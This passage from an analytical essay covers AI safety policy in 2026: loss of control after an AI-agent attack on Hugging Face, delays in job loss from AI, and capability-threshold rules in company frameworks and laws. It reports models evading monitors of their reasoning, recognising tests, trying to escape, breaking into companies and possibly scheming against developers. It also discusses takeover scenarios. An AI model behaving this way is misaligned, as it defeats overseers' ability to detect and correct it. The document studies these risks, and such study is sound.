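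Models may be gaining the abilities they seemed to lack in July. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. These results don't show that the model could run a hidden operation. But as models get better at recognising tests and evading monitors, the fact that nobody has seen them behave worse becomes less reassuring.

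This reading fits Brundage's clause best of the three. Society is dealing with loss of control now, since California is suing over it and India's central bank has drafted guidance on shutting models down. The issue would also become much larger with more capable AI, so it is both short-term and long-term, as hacking was in 2017. But people who call the catastrophic form "long-term" may mean that it is decades away or that it could arrive next year.

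### Whether to draw a line around catastrophe

Anyone who says that only a mild form of loss of control has arrived has to decide where "mild" ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against drawing a sharp line. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They say many researchers would accept this if asked, yet often talk as if the field dealt only with catastrophes caused by future systems. They also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They are looking for the most useful definition, and they think theirs would lead people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

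One of their examples comes from interpretability, the study of how a model turns its inputs into outputs. Watching what a model does may not be enough to show that it isn't deceiving people. It may not be enough to rule out discrimination either, if the fairness of a decision depends on how the model reached it. Interpretability research could therefore help with both deception, a standard long-term problem, and discrimination, a standard short-term one.

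The 2026 incidents support their argument as it applies to loss of control. A monitor that catches an agent deleting a stranger's records might also catch one setting up a hidden operation, and a laboratory that studied only catastrophes would have ignored the small cases of cheating before July. The incidents provide less evidence on whether work on biased loan decisions belongs in the same field, since fixing a lender's software would not have helped Hugging Face.

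Rejecting a sharp line also leaves open how much each harm matters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want political discussions of AI safety to include people who work on social harms as well as those who work on catastrophes. A government could agree and still spend most of its money on the largest risks, because it would judge each effort partly by the size of the harm. A regulator sometimes needs a cut-off, for example to decide which incidents a company must report within a day. It can set one for convenience without claiming that the harms on either side differ in kind.

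### Evidence that would separate the readings

The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the July attack, METR said independent investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause, and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

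If careless testing is the whole explanation, engineers should be able to trace the behaviour to specific mistakes, correct them and see it stop. OpenAI suspects that the email scripts came from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure. How often models *try* to get out is a better measure than the number of break-ins, because models that train without internet access will break into fewer companies whatever they are disposed to do. Comparing companies would also help. OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. If so, that counts against Bonta's claim that OpenAI's culture is to blame, though several companies could have been careless in the same way.

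Researchers could test how far off the catastrophic form is by giving agents a reason to hide from people and seeing whether investigators who know what to look for can find them. If the agents stayed hidden, the main reason for calling the present form mild would be gone. Catching them would be weaker evidence that the catastrophic form is far off, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

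The clearest proof of a full loss of control would be a case in which operators know what an agent is doing, try to stop it and fail. The Hugging Face attack was not such a case, because OpenAI learned of it only after it had ended. An unexplained breakdown would not be one either. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had technical failures in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that "SI" was responsible, but IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

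Some better evidence is coming. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let in four outside evaluators: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will send a team of six for four months. The team will test whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tough tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

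Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but complains that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised. OpenAI signed the agreements on 16 November, so Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March 2027. That is a few weeks after the date by which Cotra expects agents to be able to set up a hidden operation.

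## Job loss and economic upheaval

Brundage's second caveat is that the worst economic effects of AI might come after the safety problems. It does not cover small-scale job loss, which he classed as short-term. He therefore treats some economic issues as short-term and others as long-term.

The order matters because governments publish unemployment and output figures every month or quarter but have no comparable measure of how dangerous AI systems are. If Brundage was right, the labour market could stay stable until it was too late to prepare for dangerous AI, and officials might wrongly take that stability as a sign that such AI was a long way off.

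### Why mass unemployment might come later

A single AI system can be dangerous, but mass unemployment requires thousands of firms to change how they work. New AI abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. If a system cost $1 million a day to run, no company would use it to replace an accountant on $80,000 a year. But a government or an AI company could afford to run one copy, which might do enormous damage if it was good enough at hacking or political manipulation.

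AI companies are also likely to automate their own research before other firms automate much of their work. They get new models first, their staff know how to use them, and most of the work happens on computers. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. If automated research speeds up AI progress, the most capable systems could improve a great deal while ordinary firms are still learning to use older ones.

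Those firms face an adoption lag, the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it widely enough to change the economy. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with the consulting firm Accenture, estimated that AI could already automate or assist with 41% of work tasks. Yet he says only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed (Harvard Gazette, *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, 2026). Some firms give the AI faulty data, and many don't train their employees, who then use it as a better search engine. Fuller expects adoption to rise as cheaper and more specialised agents become available.

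How far mass unemployment lags behind AI's capabilities depends on how quickly firms reorganise around the technology. In a hypothetical case where AI can do most office work by 2030 and firms need ten years to reorganise, a dangerous system could exist a decade before mass unemployment. If firms need only two years, both could arrive at almost the same time.

History suggests that AI could take decades to reshape the economy, as even very powerful technologies have. But AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because a firm can start using it without building anything. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by the middle of 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. But that figure only measures how many people had tried the tools at work, and a firm can have many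 users without having changed any jobs.

### Kokotajlo on economic growth as a warning sign

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the fullest case for this order. People had told him that AI able to transform the world must be at least five years away, because otherwise economic growth would already be speeding up. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he replied that growth is a poor guide to what he cared about, the "point of no return" when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This point could come years before any visible catastrophe, for example if a government adopts a faulty safety method and stops listening to critics.

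Faster economic growth and a point of no return would each follow from some set of AI capabilities after some delay. Anyone who expects them to happen at about the same time has to show that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo saw no reason to assume either, and listed ways the point of no return could come first.

One is a political or military takeover. Speeding up the world economy may mean designing new products, building factories and displacing established companies, which takes years. Conquest can be quicker. He points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Another possibility is that rival powers keep their best AI to themselves, so that it affects the balance of power long before anyone can buy it. AI built for persuasion might also damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on how to manage the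 risks.

Kokotajlo thought that an unsafe AI might only need to convince powerful people that its safeguards worked and that the few researchers who disagreed were paranoid, without having to seize anything. This looks harder now than in 2020, when those researchers had little influence. Since the incidents of 2026, an AI would have many more worried people to convince.

Kokotajlo's historical evidence is weaker than the rest of his argument. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He cites this as a lasting shift in power that came long before the growth, though he warns against relying heavily on the analogy. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader argued that growth was already speeding up by 1700 and that national figures would be a better guide.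 Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points still held.

A stronger objection is that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a disaster, so the useful ones should show up first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. By then, he thinks, AI could probably also do enough of the tasks that make a disaster possible. This shows that growth need not speed up first, but Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could still come years after it does. He claims only that the two are loosely connected.

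Kokotajlo's argument is also about output, whereas Brundage was writing about severe economic issues in general. Many people can lose their jobs without any change in the rate of economic growth. Cheap Chinese exports eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007 and devastated manufacturing towns, without an economic takeoff. AI might similarly eliminate many jobs in call centres or law firms long before it affected world output. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports Brundage's caveat better for explosive growth than for job loss.

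### Reasons to expect the economy to change first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects extraordinary growth to begin before the most powerful systems exist. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy in a year, someone will have built and sold a slightly worse one that transforms it more slowly. His test for this "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

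An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes 23 years. "Slow" here means slower than doubling in one year. Even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history by a wide margin, and people outside AI safety research would notice it.

But the world could meet Christiano's test even if the danger came first. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to replace many workers. Later, as its price falls, the economy doubles in four years and then in one. The test measures how growth speeds up, so it can't show whether the point of no return comes before or after the speed-up.

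Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, dispute the assumption that AI companies will automate their own research first. They argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work of all kinds, with research only a small part. Research also takes many different skills, so an AI that could do all of it could probably do a large share of ordinary jobs. If they are right, people will see widespread automation before automated AI research leads to rapid, self-sustaining progress.

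Software seems to be a partial counterexample. After Anthropic's engineers began using coding agents, the lines of code they produced tripled in a month, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Erdil and Barnett expect those skills to be hard to automate. Still, AI companies might work much faster by automating only the easier half of their work.

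In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect both its economic effects and its safety risks to develop slowly. Turning a new method into a useful product takes longer than inventing it, and organisations take longer still to change around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI by deciding how much to hand over to it. On this view, the slow pace protects jobs and gives society time to deal with safety problems.

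The Hugging Face attack is a problem for the safety part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption restrains only the systems that companies are trying to sell, and the main model behind the attack had no customers whose caution could have made a difference. The harm was limited, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about catastrophes.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of job loss comes from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used its monthly records of individual workers to compare occupations exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could do much of the work, with less exposed ones. They controlled for shocks to each firm to avoid attributing a company's unrelated decline to AI. In the November 2025 version of their paper, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by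 16% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace human work rather than assist it.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* appeared in a revised version on 12 August 2026, with data to June. Since November 2022, employment among young workers had fallen by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the less exposed ones, according to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień*. If each group had started with 100 workers, the more exposed group would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the less exposed group.

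Nearly half of the gap comes from growth elsewhere, so AI did not eliminate 19% of these jobs. If hospitals hired more young people because the population was ageing, for example, the gap would have widened even if AI had no effect. Most of the adjustment came through firms hiring fewer beginners. Many of the people affected never had the job, so they don't appear in the layoff statistics.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed jobs in France. Statistics Canada found the reverse, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

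| Country and measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | down about 11% | up about 10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29, since the release of ChatGPT | down 28.3% | down 7.5% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29, late 2022 to August 2026 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

A study found that youth hiring in Canada fell more where AI was less useful. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote it, mentions American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration as competing explanations. He also thinks technology firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic, which could make a later fall in hiring look like an effect of AI.

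Germany looks more like the United States. The ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell 14% after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. But total employment rose 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell 6.4% in the least exposed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) contrasts these findings with an analysis by Eurofound, a European Union agency, which sorted occupations by how much workers actually used AI. Eurofound found that hiring had slowed about as much for people aged 30 to 49 as for young workers.

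Economists also dispute the cause of the American decline. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) notes that many blame high interest rates. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding the technology industry.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is harder to reconcile with the AI explanation. It found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline had little to do with whether their firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms using it should have cut back most. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, or their employees may have used it without telling anyone. Either possibility could make the finding consistent with the AI explanation,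 but each needs its own evidence.

Unemployment among recent American graduates gives little support to the AI explanation. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government household survey covering June to August 2026. It found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the comparisons still showed no significant increase. There was some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work, which favours one of the rival explanations.

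Both American results could still be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. She would show up as part of the decline in the payroll data but not in Fairlie and Wu's figures. She may have lost several years of useful experience and a lot of pay.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some exposed occupations, though nobody has separated its effect from those of other changes after 2022. The effect on whole economies is too small to detect reliably. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign of an effect on employment in a 14 October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The displacement so far is of the relatively small-scale kind that Brundage listed as a short-term issue.

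A calm labour market now is weak evidence about AI's later effects on jobs. The economist Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that effects so far have "very little predictive power" for those in five, ten or fifteen years. He thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but expects most of the people affected to find new work. In one scenario he wrote with two colleagues, 3 million Americans, about 2% of the labour force, are out of work at any one time because of AI.

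### What economists and Anthropic's staff expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists what would happen if AI advanced very quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Only a small share of the invited experts took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

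Respondents gave forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario 14% on average. As in the institute's earlier survey, respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so 14% is not quite a probability of rapid progress.

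Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI would cause about half of that decline, or around 10 million lost jobs. That is a very large loss, but it would be spread over two decades after machines have overtaken people at most things. If the economists are right, systems capable of serious harm could exist for many years before the worst of the job losses.

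*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff expect much faster change than the American public does. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August, and Anthropic put similar questions to 1,334 of its employees, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers said 28% of theirs. Most staff expected American unemployment, which was 4.2% at the time, to be above 12% by 2030, while most workers expected 8% or less.

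The growth rates implied by these forecasts are easier to compare as doubling times.

| Forecast or threshold | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, taking everything into account, to 2030 | 2.5% | 28 |
| Economists, rapid AI progress, late 2040s | 3.5% | 20 |
| American adults in Anthropic's survey, 2030 | 5.4% | 13 |
| Anthropic staff, 2030 | 17.1% | 4.4 |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 |

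Christiano's figure is for the world and the others are for the United States. Anthropic's researchers also calculated the two growth rates in its survey from respondents' other answers, so few respondents may have had a growth rate in mind. Even so, the typical employee's answers imply that by 2030 the economy will be growing almost fast enough for Christiano's first doubling. The economists don't expect anything close to that, even when told to assume AI that beats people at most tasks.

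Anthropic sells AI, and its value depends partly on what investors think AI will be able to do. Its staff also work with people who share their expectations, in a company organised around its own models. But a forecast of 12% unemployment makes poor advertising, and the company's economists don't simply repeat its warnings. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that McCrory's analysis found no significant effect of AI on American jobs, a month after his chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

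The two surveys point to different reasons why forecasts differ. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public agree fairly closely about how higher unemployment relates to AI doing more of a person's own work. The groups differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among experts, who disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If unemployment follows capability closely, as respondents to Anthropic's survey seem to assume, the adoption lag is short and economic upheaval won't come long after the danger. Karger and colleagues' result leaves room for a long lag, since experts who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about the economic effects.

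*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) also models an economy in which severe job loss comes quickly. AI learns from workers, makes them more productive, and displaces them if they and their employer can't agree on new terms. With parameters fitted to the American economy, employment falls by 23%, and half of that loss comes within five years. The economy can settle into a state where AI has only limited capability but unemployment is higher, while AI that improves without limit eventually brings more jobs. These results depend on the model's assumptions about bargaining and learning, but they show that mass job loss could happen before machines are superhuman at everything.

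### The likely order and what it means for policy

Mild economic effects probably appeared before mild safety problems. Young people's employment in American jobs exposed to AI began to fall after late 2022, well before AI agents broke into other companies in 2026. This order holds only if AI caused at least part of the fall, and it depends on what counts as a mild safety problem, since people were already complaining about false and harmful chatbot answers in 2023.

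The evidence for severe effects leans slightly towards Brundage's order. A dangerous system can do harm before anyone has bought it, and economists expect the largest job losses to take decades even if AI advances very quickly. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* reports that the extreme scenario in Anthropic's modelling, with unemployment at 11.9% by 2030, would probably require both self-improving AI and very rapid adoption. Self-improving AI is one of safety researchers' biggest worries, so in that scenario too, a major safety risk would arrive before mass unemployment.

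This evidence covers only the economic half of the comparison. Nobody has data on whether or when a safety catastrophe will happen, and the incidents of 2026 can't be used to predict a date. If no catastrophe ever happens, severe job loss will have come first by default. The lag is also uncertain, because the historical examples come from technologies that could not help firms install them. An AI agent that can rewrite a company's software and train its staff might remove much of the delay that Fuller describes.

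Even if severe job loss comes last, governments may need to start preparing for it early, because the policies for it are so different from existing ones. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, compared with 37.4% for a universal basic income and 13.7% for a job guarantee. Retraining can work when other parts of the economy still need workers. One study of an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade found that the programme shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000.

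Retraining does not help a worker if AI can also do the new job. Anthropic's economists estimate that in their extreme scenario, it would take transfers of around 9% of GDP to keep affected workers' incomes where they would have been without AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale to workers displaced by a new technology. A government could expand retraining within a year or two, but it would probably need much longer to agree on who should pay for the transfers and how to collect the money.

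## Rules that apply once a model reaches a set capability

Officials who disagree about when a problem will arrive can still agree on what to do once it does. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, sets out rules that require certain safeguards if an AI model has a certain capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer may have to wait. A company might promise, for example, that once a model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, it will block such requests and guard the model's files against theft. Brundage's distinction depends on both capability and dates, but this promise depends only on capability, so people who expect human-level AI in five years and people who expect it in fifty can both support it.

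A rule that applies once a model reaches a set capability needs a definition of that capability stated in advance, a test for it, a safeguard, and someone to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough. Companies adopted the idea before legislators did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

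The newsletter Transformer describes a related 2024 proposal in which either a model's capabilities or harms that have already happened could trigger a response. Harms are easier to verify than capabilities, but responding to a harm means acting after someone has suffered it.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold

Under the conditional rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

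In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. OpenAI confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, less than seven months after the first High rating. Anyone writing a date into law in February would have had to guess how long that step would take.

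OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections two days after the model's Critical rating, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the strongest tools and warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work. A model that reaches a threshold can still be released if its safeguards are judged good enough, so the rule's strictness depends on how strictly people judge them.

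The attack on Hugging Face showed that safeguards that begin at release come too late. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

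### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every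 competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which seems the most likely case. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such a race.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promise in making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), replies that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. That is fair, but outsiders could hold the company to the old promise much more easily than to the new wording, "strongly consider." Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the promise would no longer apply if a law bound its rivals too.

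### Four laws and their proxies

Legislatures have begun to pass such laws, and GovAI notes that they built partly on the company frameworks. But legislatures mostly use proxies for capability to decide which developers to cover, because proxies are easier to measure and tend to rise with it.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below this threshold. The threshold is a proxy for a definition based on capability, under which a model qualifies if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Like "today" in Brundage's definitions, that standard changes over time, so a model could stop meeting it without becoming less capable.

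The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, uses capability more directly, because signatories define levels of risk by what a model can do. They must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU published the code in July 2025, so a regulator had listed loss of control as a risk a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

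California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's SB 53 uses compute and revenue as proxies to choose which developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but lets those developers set the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer above the revenue threshold.

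Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This last duty can apply before a model is released. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists systems beyond meaningful human control among the catastrophic risks the bill covers.

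| Law | Proxy for the main duties | Role of capability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Relative definition behind the number; risk levels in the voluntary code | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Developers set their own thresholds | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Developers set their own thresholds | Takes effect January 2027 |
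| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Developers set their own thresholds; outsiders audit compliance | Most duties from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Congress could still override the states' laws. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have replaced significant parts of them, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since publicly opposed broad pre-emption.

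### How a computing threshold ages

The advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts, without having a model to test. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of pieces of text in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

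A fixed compute threshold gradually stops singling out the most advanced models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be far less advanced than the leading models of their time.

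Dangerous models can also fall below the compute threshold as training methods improve. In an example from Anthropic, methods become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the European threshold. The revenue condition can also exclude dangerous models, because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

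Defenders of these proxies can reply that a legislature can change a threshold. The Commission may adjust the European one, and California requires a yearly review of its definitions. This works if officials keep up with what models can do as well as how much computing power went into them.

### Measuring a threshold

Direct tests of capability also stop being informative once the best models pass nearly everything in them. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure models able to do work that takes a skilled person more than 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached at least that level. If a rule had taken effect at 40 hours, METR's tasks could not have shown whether a model had reached that threshold.

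Anthropic had this difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. By August its best task-based tests had saturated, according to one blogger's reading of its risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

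A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. The policy also accepts the overall speed of progress as evidence. If the pace doubles, so that two years of progress happen in one, that would meet the threshold too, provided that AI doing the research is plausibly a large part of the cause and progress seems likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

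The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's progress had roughly doubled.

Even the speed of progress was hard to judge. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

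This review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR found that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold lies inside that interval, so the measurement could not show whether the speed-up had reached it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

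On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy permits this, and Zinner gives a good reason for it: benchmark results appear only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them may decide too late. But rules of this kind were meant to make forecasts unnecessary, and this one took effect because of a forecast that outsiders could not check.

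A rule can also apply when a company is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold, which reduces the need for precise tests. OpenAI slowed Astra's release while it was still unsure of the rating. Anthropic committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. If the model turns out not to have crossed one, the company has written an unnecessary report. This approach is harder to defend when the precaution is a long pause.

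### Who decides, and who can move the line

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. The officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Both men presumably have much to gain if the company succeeds. The board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models add much of the risk anyway.

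With outside review, a developer is no longer the only judge of its own work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR can publish such a judgement, but it cannot order a delay. Illinois's auditors will have the narrower task of checking whether a developer complies with its duties, so a company with weak thresholds could pass.

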